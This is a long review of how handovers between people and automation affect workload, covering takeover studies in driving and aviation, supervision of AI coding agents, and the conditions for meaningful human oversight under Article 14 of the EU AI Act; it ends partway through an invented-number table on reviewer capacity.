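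## What does passing control back and forth cost?

Average workload over a whole drive or shift can hide the moments when control passes between the person and the automation. A driver may rate an hour of automated driving as easy even if it included a few very demanding seconds when they had to take over. If the automation switches on and off all day, its operator goes through many of these handovers. Each one takes time and may also raise the operator's workload for a while afterwards.

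### From the alert to stable control

Suppose a level 3 car detects roadworks ahead and chimes to ask the driver to take over. The driver has to notice the chime, work out what is happening on the road, decide whether to brake or change lanes, carry out the maneuver, and settle back into ordinary driving. Researchers usually call the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate response the takeover time. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the hazard. A three-second takeover is comfortable with a ten-second budget but too slow with a two-second one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews how takeover time and time budget relate to the outcome.

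Sekadakis and Yannis, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 51 studies of level 2 and level 3 systems and found that takeover times were 64.7 percent shorter with an alert. A reduction of that size would cut a six-second takeover to about two seconds. Displays projected onto the windshield shortened takeover times by 14.8 percent. According to *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), drivers often respond faster to a vibration in the hands than to one in the seat, although this depends on the context.

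Drivers supervising an automated car often take over without an alert because they see the car about to make a mistake. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) therefore measures drivers' responses in real traffic relative to the moment the system disengaged. Takeover times from simulators that alert drivers with a chime are weak evidence of how long a Tesla driver needs to realize that something is wrong.

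The out-of-the-loop problem arises mainly in the second step, when people rebuild their picture of the situation. In a classic experiment, *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that helped make the decisions or made them itself. When the program failed, people who had relied on it were slower to decide, which was associated with lower situation awareness. People lost less awareness if they had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working out answers to passively receiving them. Their results fit the later meta-analysis, which found that performance after a failure got worse as automation increased, although deciding on a route is a much slower task than avoiding a truck.

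Evidence from driving is more mixed. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner. But greater awareness did not always make the takeover safer or, especially in complex situations, shorter. In one study it cites, awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on collision risk or on how sharply drivers responded, whereas mental stress made both worse. Awareness may not help much if the driver has no mental capacity left to use it.

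Drivers taking back control seem to decide much as they do in an emergency during manual driving. In the most promising models, evidence that a response is needed builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the driver then acts. In a made-up example with a threshold of 3 units, a driver who sees brake lights and gains 2 units of evidence per second decides after 1.5 seconds, while one who is still working out which lane is closed gains 1 unit per second and needs 3 seconds.

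Taking back control quickly doesn't necessarily mean doing it well. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harder acceleration, lengthwise and sideways, and with more variation in lane position. Drivers who rush may act before they are fully aware of the situation and correct their mistakes afterwards. Urgent situations could also cause both the fast response and the harsh maneuver, so the correlation doesn't show that a slower response would have been better.

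Noticing an alert takes time but probably little effort. The driver's workload is probably highest during the next three steps, because the car keeps moving while the driver works out what to do.

### Workload after a switch

In *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan (2023) studied the last step, settling, in the third of three experiments with 40 people each. The participants, nearly all in the military, spent 20 minutes on a set of simulated cockpit tasks: keeping a target centered with a joystick, watching lights, managing fuel and answering radio calls. The joystick task switched between manual and automatic after 5, 10 and 15 minutes. Participants rated their workload as a percentage once a minute.

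Automation reduced workload overall, with an average rating of 37 for automatic tracking and 51 for manual tracking. But people's pupils were larger just after a switch than just before it. The difference was significant when Rowan compared the 5, 15 or 30 seconds on either side of the switch, but not over 60 seconds or more. Rowan concluded that switching raises workload for up to 30 seconds, even though automation is meant to lower it.

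The extra effort may last less than 30 seconds, since a burst of only a few seconds could raise the average for the whole half minute. Rowan timed the workload ratings to fall 30 seconds before and after each switch. These ratings averaged 39 with automatic tracking and 50 with manual tracking, almost the same as in the session as a whole, so people seem to have largely recovered within 30 seconds of a switch. Performance did not change significantly around the switches, although the software averaged scores over five seconds and could have missed a brief dip.

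The experiment also combined switches in both directions, so it can't show whether taking control back is more disruptive than giving it up. Because each person did both light and heavy versions of the other tasks, at least one of the three switches coincided with a change in those tasks. A short-lived disruption from switching is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Confusion about who is in control may be a bigger problem. Fifteen of the 40 people did not immediately notice that automatic tracking was on, despite extra training and six cues they could see or hear. In Rowan's second experiment, six people misread the mode and got no reduction in workload. Someone who keeps working the joystick after the computer has taken over still has the drawbacks of switching but doesn't benefit from the automation.

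### How long automation has to stay on

Even when people notice every switch, a spell of automation has to last long enough to make up for the switches at either end. Take an invented case in which automation lowers workload by 10 points for as long as it is on, and each switch costs 30 point-minutes, for example 30 extra points for one minute. For a spell of *t* minutes:

net saving = 10 × t − 2 × 30

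The automation reduces total workload only if it stays on for more than six minutes at a time, so the same amount of automation can help or hurt depending on how a system divides it up. A single thirty-minute spell removes 300 point-minutes of workload and its two switches add 60, for a net reduction of 240. Six five-minute spells also remove 300, but their twelve switches add 360, so total workload rises by 60 point-minutes.

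Rowan's results suggest a much shorter break-even time for a simple joystick task. Automatic tracking lowered the ratings by about 13.5 points. Pupil size doesn't convert into rating points, but even if each switch added 20 points for half a minute, two switches would add 20 point-minutes, which the automation would offset in about a minute and a half. Driving could easily have a longer break-even time, because a driver has to catch up on more than a target's position.

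This arithmetic also weights every point-minute equally. A short peak just before a collision matters far more than the same load spread over a quiet half hour, so automation could lower a driver's total workload and still make the drive more dangerous.

### Automation triggered by bodily signals

Adaptive automation takes over or returns tasks according to the situation or the operator's measured state. In principle, this should provide help during overload and leave people with enough to do the rest of the time. Aricò and colleagues built such a system for a realistic air traffic control simulator. It worked in five steps:

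1. **Record.** Nine electrodes picked up brain activity from each controller's scalp. Software removed the effect of blinks and discarded stretches distorted by speech or movement.
2. **Classify.** Each controller first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic, which taught the software how that person's theta and alpha activity differed between the two. It then turned new recordings into a workload score, averaged over 30 seconds.
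3. **Trigger.** If the score passed the controller's personal threshold, the software classified the workload as high.
4. **Hand over.** The radar display then took over some of the filtering. It hid aircraft that were irrelevant to the controller's sector, showed only critical alerts, highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio and made collision warnings more conspicuous.
5. **Check.** The software kept updating the score, and removed the help when the score fell below the threshold.

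Twelve student controllers each worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with this help available and one without. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five. The brain-based workload score rose significantly from the light to the heavy period without the help (p = 0.03) but not with it (p = 0.65), and the score in heavy traffic was lower with the help (p = 0.04). Controllers also responded faster with the help (p = 0.045). Their NASA-TLX ratings were lower too, but not significantly (p = 0.068), possibly because each rating covered the whole scenario, including the part where they needed little help.

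These results are encouraging, but they don't show that measuring the controllers' brain activity was necessary. Leaving a tidier display on all the time might have worked just as well. A fair test would give some controllers the same help, but at times copied from another person's session. The workload score is also an imperfect measure of success, because alpha activity responds to visual engagement and could have changed just from having less on the screen. And the system never took an aircraft away from the controllers, so they didn't face the hardest part of a takeover.

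Misjudging workload does more harm when the system takes over whole tasks. Aricò and colleagues' software correctly distinguished easy from hard calibration traffic about 75 percent of the time. Zhang, Yin and Wang (2017), in *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, combined brain and heart signals from seven volunteers and sorted their workload into five levels with about 80 percent accuracy. Their system made one judgment every ten seconds, so it would be wrong a little more than once a minute on average. If every wrong judgment triggered a switch, few periods of automation would last long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort of switching. Zhang and colleagues tested their system's benefit only in a computer simulation, and they cite a simulated flight experiment suggesting that frequently reallocating tasks may increase the operator's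 load.

Averaging the score over a longer period reduces false switches but delays help. With a 30-second average, a sudden emergency may be half over before the score reaches the threshold. Bodily signals therefore seem better suited to triggering help during a busy 15 minutes than during a ten-second crisis.

### Adaptive driving of an unmanned vehicle

An experiment with a simulated ground robot shows how adaptive automation can fail even without classification errors. In *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment* (Taylor, 2012), people drove the robot along a route, looked for armed people in its video feed, and watched a map for symbols that appeared, disappeared or moved. Automation could do the driving for one group and beep whenever the map changed for the other.

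Each of the 60 participants did some sessions with their aid always on and others with an adaptive version, which switched on when the map task became harder and off when it became easier. Heart rate variability in the table is the change from rest, and lower values suggest a higher workload.

| Measure | Driving aid, always on | Driving aid, adaptive | Beep, always on | Beep, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
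| Map changes correctly identified | 43.3% | 40.8% | 59.7% | 50.3% |
| Heart rate variability | 17.5 | 11.2 | −2.1 | 3.3 |

The adaptive driving aid made people slightly worse at the map task and apparently raised their workload. The adaptive beep also hurt performance but lowered workload. Taylor's explanation is that the map and the video overloaded people visually. The beep relieved that load but the driving aid didn't, so on this account, switching the driving aid on and off to match the difficulty of a visual task only distracted people.

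A simpler explanation for the driving result is that people drove by hand for half of each session, since the adaptive aid was on for only 12 of the 24 minutes. That alone could make workload higher than with constant automation, and moving a joystick can affect the heart directly. Each session had only three switches, so the switches themselves are unlikely to explain much of the average.

The aid also responded three minutes late, to imitate the time a real system would need to detect a change. It was therefore on for half of the difficult periods and half of the easy ones, no better than switching it at random.

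Not all of the experiment's results support Taylor's conclusion that adaptive driving automation is clearly detrimental. People spotted 75 percent of the armed threats with adaptive aids and 71 percent with constant ones, and their ratings of mental demand and effort did not differ significantly. The experiment is weak evidence about the effects of switching control. It better supports the recommendation that designers check whether people do just as well with the automation left on before building an adaptive system.

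### Letting the operator decide

If switches cause problems partly because they take people by surprise, letting people approve them should help. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025) with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four 10-minute sessions of cockpit tasks similar to Rowan's. A computer model estimated their workload from the tasks in progress, which avoided the errors that come with estimating it from bodily signals.

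In the voluntary sessions, the system suggested automating a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. In the forced sessions, the system made the switch itself and the aviator could not reverse it. The researchers tested both kinds of session with each of two displays. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching, which the opaque display lacked.

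| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Light-monitoring score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
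| Anticipating what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The benefit of voluntary switching is the strongest result. When aviators approved the switches, they understood the situation better with either display and did much better on the radio task. They also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as a sign of trust. When the system forced the switch, aviators kept checking a task they no longer had to do, which used up some of the attention the automation was supposed to free.

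Part of the gain in understanding may come from the test itself. While the simulation was frozen, the researchers asked several questions, including which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Aviators who had pressed the switches themselves could answer that one from memory without understanding the rest of the situation any better. The radio scores don't have this problem, so voluntary switching probably has a real benefit.

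However, choice did not make the work feel easier. Average TLX ratings were between 60 and 62 in all four conditions. This result does not support the view that stress depends on choice and control, though ten-minute sessions with nothing at stake are a weak test of it. Considering each suggestion also takes a little effort, which might have offset some of the relief of having a choice.

The findings on transparency are much less convincing. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload, reduced multitasking efficiency and made it harder to anticipate events, and they recommend opaque displays with voluntary switching as the default. But in their own averages, multitasking efficiency, light monitoring and anticipation were all better with the transparent display. The main statistical test combined many measures and could show that the displays differed, but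 not which was better. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study supports asking operators before switching but not hiding the system's reasoning from them.

### When a switch is worth making

Switching control is most likely to help when a person faces several minutes of heavy demand, can see the change coming, and can hand over the part of the work causing the overload. It is most likely to add load when the spells are short, when the person can't easily tell who is in control, or when the system returns a task during an emergency. Handing back a task at a quiet moment might help someone who is underloaded, if they first have time to catch up on the situation.

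Designers can prevent some unnecessary switching by using two thresholds. For example, a system might take over a task when estimated workload rises above 70 and offer it back only when workload falls below 40. An operator whose workload wanders between 50 and 65 would see no switches, whereas a single threshold at 60 would trigger one every time workload crossed it. Vogl and colleagues' system used separate limits for overload and underload in this way. A minimum time between switches would also help.

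Asking for approval only works if there is time to answer. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground or a driver has lost consciousness, the system has to act at once, and the extra workload of a forced switch is worth accepting. For less urgent problems, changing the display, as Aricò and colleagues did, may bring much of the relief without anyone having to take control back.

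## Do people who delegate to AI agents carry less load?

People who work with AI agents also pass control back and forth, sometimes many times an hour, but they usually have more time to respond than a driver does. A coding agent that stops to ask a question can wait for the answer. But its work is harder to judge than a car's lane position, which a driver can see at once. An agent adding a feature to a program may change a dozen files, and a serious mistake might not show when the program runs.

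The work of supervising an agent also tends to come in bursts. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, six to nine times an average adult's reading speed. Most people can't follow work at that speed, so they wait and then review a lot at once. In CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*, Jack Downey, who builds automation systems with AI, describes constantly waiting and switching tasks, because one task might take five seconds, another fifty seconds and another five minutes.

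Many people start another agent while they wait for the first to finish. Eight of the 14 experienced developers Long and colleagues interviewed at Microsoft typically ran three coding sessions at once. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba in which customer service workers supervised an AI agent's chats while handling other chats themselves. The company counted both kinds of chat equally in its workload assessments, so a worker's official workload didn't fall when the agent took over a chat.

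An hour of work with agents can therefore include difficult reviewing, idle waiting and rapid switching. Difficult reviewing should produce the effects the strain view predicts, while idle waiting could bring relief or boredom. A single workload rating for the hour would combine all three.

### Rating the tools and rating the tasks

Developers generally report that AI makes their work easier. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked professional engineers how AI assistants affected the mental effort of their work, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). Among the 94 who answered both times, the average was 3.74 in October 2024 and 3.60 in April 2025. Both averages are on the "better" side, and the decline was not significant.

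Over the same six months, the engineers' work shifted significantly from creating code toward checking it. In the second survey, 82 percent of respondents said they spent less time writing code than they would without AI. Ratings of mental effort did not become clearly worse, as they arguably should have if supervising were much harder than programming. Vella and Blincoe describe the engineers' experience as eroding, but the evidence that mental effort got worse is weak. The survey also included only people still using the tools, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on them. The most common tools were Copilot and ChatGPT, not dedicated agents.

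In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Most reported a lighter workload, but many also found supervising the agent mentally demanding, even though people who reviewed code carefully often approved the agent's actions without a close look. Delegating to an agent can apparently lighten a person's work and still be a strain.

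AI looks less helpful when developers rate individual tasks than when they rate the tools in general. For *Beyond Productivity* (2026), Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues had 21 developers at the software company SAP keep a paper diary for four working days in 2025. For each task, the developers noted whether they had used generative AI and rated their cognitive load from 1 to 7. They rated tasks with AI about one point higher than tasks without it, after the researchers adjusted for the length and general type of the task. By comparison, development work scored 0.6 points higher than meetings and other collaboration. Yet the same developers tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort.

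One possible reason is that people turn to AI for their hardest problems. The researchers sorted tasks into only three broad types, so they couldn't rule this out. Another is that AI makes work more intense but shorter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes four hours by hand at a load of 4, or an hour and a half with AI at a load of 5:

by hand: 4 × 4 = 16 load-hours

with AI: 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 load-hours

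The developer could truthfully rate the task as harder with AI and still feel that AI saves effort. But if they fill the remaining two and a half hours with more AI-supported tasks at the same load, their total load for the four hours rises to 20.

The SAP developers also wore wristbands that recorded heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature. After accounting for the type and length of a task and whether it involved AI, the researchers found no detectable link between its load rating and the heart or skin conductance measures. Steadier skin temperature went with slightly higher ratings, but it accounted for only about 1.4 percent of the variation. These results give reason for caution about using wristbands to measure workload in an office. They don't show that AI left the developers physically calm, because the analysis didn't test whether the signals changed with AI use.

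The diary recorded AI use only as yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish agents from chatbots. The researchers had also encouraged everyone to use AI for at least an hour a day, so some of the use may not have been entirely voluntary.

### Brain activity with a chat assistant and an agent

*The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on agents. It is a study of "vibe coding", which means describing what a program should do and leaving the code to AI. Eleven students with programming experience each completed two 20-minute sessions while wearing an EEG headset. In one session they used GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers questions and proposes changes for the person to apply. In the other they used the Cursor agent, which inspects the project and edits the files itself. They worked on a program of their own in one session and on a web application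 they had never seen in the other.

The researchers estimated load from the ratio of frontal theta to parietal alpha power. They divided the ratio during the task by the ratio at rest and took the natural logarithm of the result, so 0 means the same as at rest and *x* means e^*x* times the resting level.

| Median load | Own project | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 0.67 (2.0 times rest), 6 students | 0.25 (1.3 times rest), 5 students |
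| Agent | 0.94 (2.6 times rest), 3 students | 0.49 (1.6 times rest), 6 students |

On both kinds of project, the ratio was about 30 percent higher with the agent than with the chat assistant. The difference was largest when students were writing prompts (2.2 times the resting level versus 1.5) and looking at the running program (2.1 versus 1.6), and much smaller when they were reading the AI's output. This pattern makes some sense, because students tended to ask the agent for bigger changes and describe what they wanted in more detail.

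The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two figures in each column come from different people. Five students used the chat assistant on the unfamiliar code and the agent on their own project, and the other six did the reverse. In the group of five, load was much higher with the agent than with the chat assistant, at 2.6 times rest compared with 1.3. In the group of six it was lower, at 1.6 compared with 2.0. Both differences mix the effect of the tool with the effect of the project. If working on one's own project adds the same amount with either tool, averaging the two changes removes the project effect:

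effect of the agent ≈ [(0.94 − 0.25) + (0.49 − 0.67)] / 2 ≈ 0.26

The ratio is again about 30 percent higher with the agent, but only nine students had usable EEG from both sessions. Schutz and colleagues excluded two recordings of agent sessions because of poor signals, leaving 20 sessions and only three people who used the agent on their own project. They did not test the EEG differences statistically, and one or two unusual students could have produced them.

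The study also had no condition without AI, so it can only compare an agent with a chat assistant. Both might be easier or harder than programming alone. Schutz and colleagues still present their results as contradicting the belief that delegating to an agent lowers cognitive load. They also cite an earlier study, *Code with Me or for Me?*, in which developers needed less effort to finish tasks with an agent than with a more limited assistant, though they did not always understand what the agent had done.

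Schutz and colleagues measured motivation by frontal asymmetry, where positive values suggest approach and negative values suggest withdrawal. When students worked on their own projects, the median was −0.04 with the agent and 0.38 with the chat assistant. When they used the agent on unfamiliar code, it was 0.17. Readings were strong in either direction in 5 percent of two-second stretches with the agent and 21 percent with the chat assistant. The researchers interpret the near-neutral readings as indifference, which they call "interest atrophy". They suggest that a result is less rewarding when the agent has made the choices behind it.

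That explanation fits the view that stress depends on choice and control, and indifference would also fit the underload view. But the evidence for indifference is thin. The researchers did not subtract a resting baseline from this measure, so a student could look indifferent while being quite interested. They also asked everyone to let the agent make the changes, so the study didn't test what happens when students choose how much to delegate.

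The change in behavior is better established, because the researchers tested it by comparing each student's two sessions. Students read the code after about two-thirds of their prompts with the chat assistant and about a third with the agent (p = 0.006). They looked at the running program after 47 percent of prompts with the chat assistant and 83 percent with the agent. The most common pattern with the agent was to go straight from the prompt to the program, without reading the code or the agent's account of what it had done.

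This shift might explain part of the higher load. A student who sees only that a button doesn't work has to infer what the agent got wrong. A moving program may also be more visually engaging than text, which would lower alpha power and raise the ratio without any extra thinking. But the ratio was also higher with the agent during prompt writing, so visual engagement probably isn't the whole explanation. The EEG results slightly favor the strain view over the relief view.

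### Reading code with and without AI

A second experiment from November 2026 did include a condition without AI, although it used a chatbot instead of an agent. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 20 computer science students to read six short pieces of Java code and answer a quiz on each. For three of the pieces, students could ask Google's Gemini questions while reading but not during the quiz. Throughout, they also did the vibrating version of the detection response task that driving researchers use.

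Students pressed the button 12.7 percent more slowly when they read with AI than when they read without it. After reading with AI, they were still 6.9 percent slower during the quiz, when it was no longer available. The researchers left out periods when students were typing, since typing would have delayed the button press. Workload ratings on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly, and quiz scores were nearly the same, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without.

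The pattern resembles the one in partially automated cars, where responses also tend to be a little slower while workload ratings stay about the same or fall. Disengagement could plausibly explain slow responses on a long, quiet drive, but it seems less likely here, and the strain view explains the pattern better. The students had only a few minutes to understand the code before a quiz, and the AI gave them a second screen of text to read and compare with the code.

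The slower responses during the quiz are harder to interpret. White and colleagues attribute them to load carried over from using AI, but some students may instead have put off part of the work until the quiz. Roughly a quarter described relying on the AI's explanation instead of the code. The code remained visible during the quiz, so these students may have had to work out then what the others already understood.

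The effect may also be smaller among professionals. Half of the students rarely or never used language models, so they were learning to use the tool as well as reading the code. As in the study of drivers' commutes, the statistical model did not account for differences in how much AI slowed each student, so the result probably looks more certain than it is.

### How people ease off

In both experiments, people worked for a few minutes at a time under observation. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about their everyday use. The users said they checked the AI's work less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, and after it had done well for a while. One described becoming "mindless" once they knew the AI was doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

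Some people deliberately accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully, because they thought careful checking wasn't worth the time. Others realized they had done so only when something went wrong. One person started paying attention again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. The interviewers had asked specifically for occasions like these, so the answers show how such lapses happen but not how often.

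These accounts partly fit the underload view. The users disengaged from work that rarely needed them, much as a driver might. But several sounded relieved rather than bored or tired, and they spent the spare time on something they preferred. A low workload can be pleasant even when it makes people worse at checking.

The same researchers then watched 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in checks did not catch. People fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they did not fix the defect and 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they did.

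People were more vigilant after an obvious failure, but the effect did not seem to last. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the agent's code had visibly failed on the task immediately before, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, fatigue or depleted attention would be hard to blame, since neither should depend on a single success. It seems more likely that people adjusted their trust in the agent.

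Heart and breathing measures did not differ reliably between tasks with and without defects, or between defects that people fixed and those they missed. Signs of arousal declined gradually over the session, probably as people settled in. These results don't support the idea that supervising an agent is physically stressful, but people faced no consequences for missing a defect, and averages over a whole task could hide a brief response.

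### The "brain fry" survey

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, produced the most widely reported survey on the subject. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* introduces the survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, which Julie Bedard and colleagues described in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 percent of those who used AI said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. CBS News reports the figure as about one in seven workers, which would overstate the share of all workers surveyed if some of them did not use AI.

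The question probably affected the answer. People had to judge whether AI had caused their fatigue, which is hard to know about oneself. Anyone who had "ever" felt this way could say yes, so one bad afternoon would count as much as months of exhaustion.

According to ITPro, workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload than those with little oversight. These differences may be modest in practice. On a five-point scale, for example, a 12 percent increase would raise an average score from 2.5 to 2.8.

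News reports also differ on what "oversight" meant. ITPro describes it as directly overseeing AI agents. But *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of high oversight, and contrasts it with an agent completing administrative tasks. If this description is right, the result may apply more to people who check chatbot output than to people who supervise agents.

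According to HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees*, the workers with brain fry also reported 11 percent more minor errors, such as formatting problems, and 39 percent more major errors with serious consequences. The same people reported both the fatigue and the errors, so the link could partly reflect how critical they are of themselves. Thirty-four percent of the workers with brain fry were actively planning to leave their jobs, compared with 25 percent of other AI users.

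BCG reports that AI can help workers avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive tasks and leaves time for more creative ones. The news site HODL FM reports that burnout scores were 15 percent lower among people who used AI this way. Axios describes the benefit as less "brain fry", the researchers' term for acute mental fatigue, and CBS News describes it as less stress. BCG's wording is the safest guide because the researchers distinguished brain fry from burnout, which is emotional and builds up over time.

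The survey therefore gives some support to three of the four views. Fatigue among people with a lot to oversee fits the strain view, and lower exhaustion among those who hand over routine tasks fits the relief view. HCAMag also reports more mental fatigue among employees who felt pressured by their teams to use AI, as the view based on choice and responsibility would predict. The survey seems to offer little evidence for or against the underload view.

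All of these links come from one survey at one point in time. People in demanding jobs may have both more AI to oversee and more reasons to be tired, and someone who is already exhausted may find any tool harder to supervise. BCG also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it advises companies on how to organize work, and Bedard recommends that they redesign jobs around AI and train their staff. That is a good reason for independent researchers to repeat the survey, though it isn't evidence that the figures are wrong. Ideally, they would follow the same workers over time as their oversight duties grow.

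### What happens to the time that agents free

Longer studies suggest that employees may not get to keep the time AI saves. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, of a US technology company with 200 staff. AI tools increased employees' workload, which led to more burnout. A study of one company can't show how common this is, but the result matches what developers told Long and colleagues in interviews about running agents in parallel.

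Those developers typically started extra sessions to avoid waiting for the first one. One who ran five or six agents at a time was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Others failed to notice that an agent had stalled or needed input, or lost track of what each session was working on. Waiting for a single agent might leave a person with too little to do, but these developers had replaced the waiting with more supervision than they could comfortably manage.

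Long and colleagues built a dashboard to help developers supervise several AI agents and tested it with 16 developers on short coding tasks. With the dashboard, developers completed 63 percent more tickets (small units of work) and reported spending less effort on keeping track of the agents and switching between them. The largest number of agents they supervised at once also rose by one, on average. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. Better displays can apparently reduce the work of following several agents without making it easier to judge what the agents produce.

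Responsibility can also add to the load. One person Alami and colleagues interviewed said that AI had not eased the job's mental load. This person felt obliged to do more because AI made it possible, and had to check the result line by line because they were accountable for it. Both pressures could exist even if supervising each piece of work took less effort than doing it by hand.

Researchers could separate the effect of using agents from the effect of a bigger workload by comparing three groups of developers. One group would do a fixed set of tasks by hand, another would do the same tasks with agents, and a third would use agents and take on as many extra tasks as they liked. If the second group ended the day less tired than the first but the third did not, the extra tasks would be a more likely cause of the exhaustion than supervising the agents.

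## Can a human supervisor keep meaningful control?

A person can approve every step an AI agent takes and still have almost no influence over what it does. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, permission to intervene and a way to change what happens. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls approval without real influence "fictional human oversight" and adds that reviewers need expertise, and enough protection within their organization to exercise independent judgment.

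Both lists leave out the reviewer's own condition, which Sterz and colleagues include. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their view that an effective overseer needs a way to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize when to do so, control over their own conduct (which fatigue or alcohol can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly.

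These accounts suggest that a supervisor has meaningful control if they know what is happening, can change it, have time to do so and are in a fit state to act. The supervisor needs all four, because a stop button, for example, doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed the problem.

| Condition | Driver of a partially automated car | Person approving an AI agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Sees the road but has to infer the car's plan | Sees the request but often not the steps behind it |
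| Power | Can steer or brake at any moment | Can refuse, but may be unable to undo earlier steps |
| Time | Sometimes only a second or two | The agent can wait, but other requests pile up |
| Fit state | May be tired or daydreaming after a long, quiet stretch | May be approving out of habit after many similar requests |

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit checks, law enforcement and medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Providers must supply each system in a form that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

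- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely

These requirements did not yet apply in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension.

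Article 14 covers in some detail what an overseer must understand and have the power to do. It does not specify how much time an overseer must have for each decision, or how long a person can keep reviewing before they need a rest. Its main requirement about the overseer's state of mind is awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. Context matters because an employer, not the provider, usually decides how many cases a reviewer gets in an hour.

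Knowing the limits of automated checks seems to be weak protection by itself. Dissanayake and colleagues told people at the start of their coding experiment that the built-in checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code. People still failed to fix 43 of the 71 hidden defects.

### How much can one reviewer check?

Suppose that an agent sends its supervisor 200 approval requests a day, and that checking one properly takes three minutes:

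200 × 3 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours

If a reviewer must check 200 requests a day and each takes three minutes, the work takes ten hours, which is longer than a normal working day even without breaks or other duties. A reviewer with six hours available can either spend 1.8 minutes on each request or check only 120 of them.

To see how each choice affects the quality of checking, suppose also that 10 of the 200 requests are harmful. A three-minute check catches 80 percent of harmful requests, and each further three minutes catches 80 percent of those the reviewer has still missed. For a check that lasts *t* minutes:

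share caught = 1 − 0.2^(*t*/3)

The table compares five arrangements using invented numbers. In the last two, software picks out the requests that look riskiest. Its selection includes nine of the ten harmful requests in the first of these arrangements and eight in the second.

| Arrangement | Time needed | Harmful requests the reviewer sees | Harmful requests caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
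| All 200, 3 minutes each | 10 hours | 10 | 8.0 |
| All 200, 1.8 minutes each | 6 hours | 10 | 6.2 |
| 120 at random, 3 minutes each | 6 hours | 6 | 4.8 |
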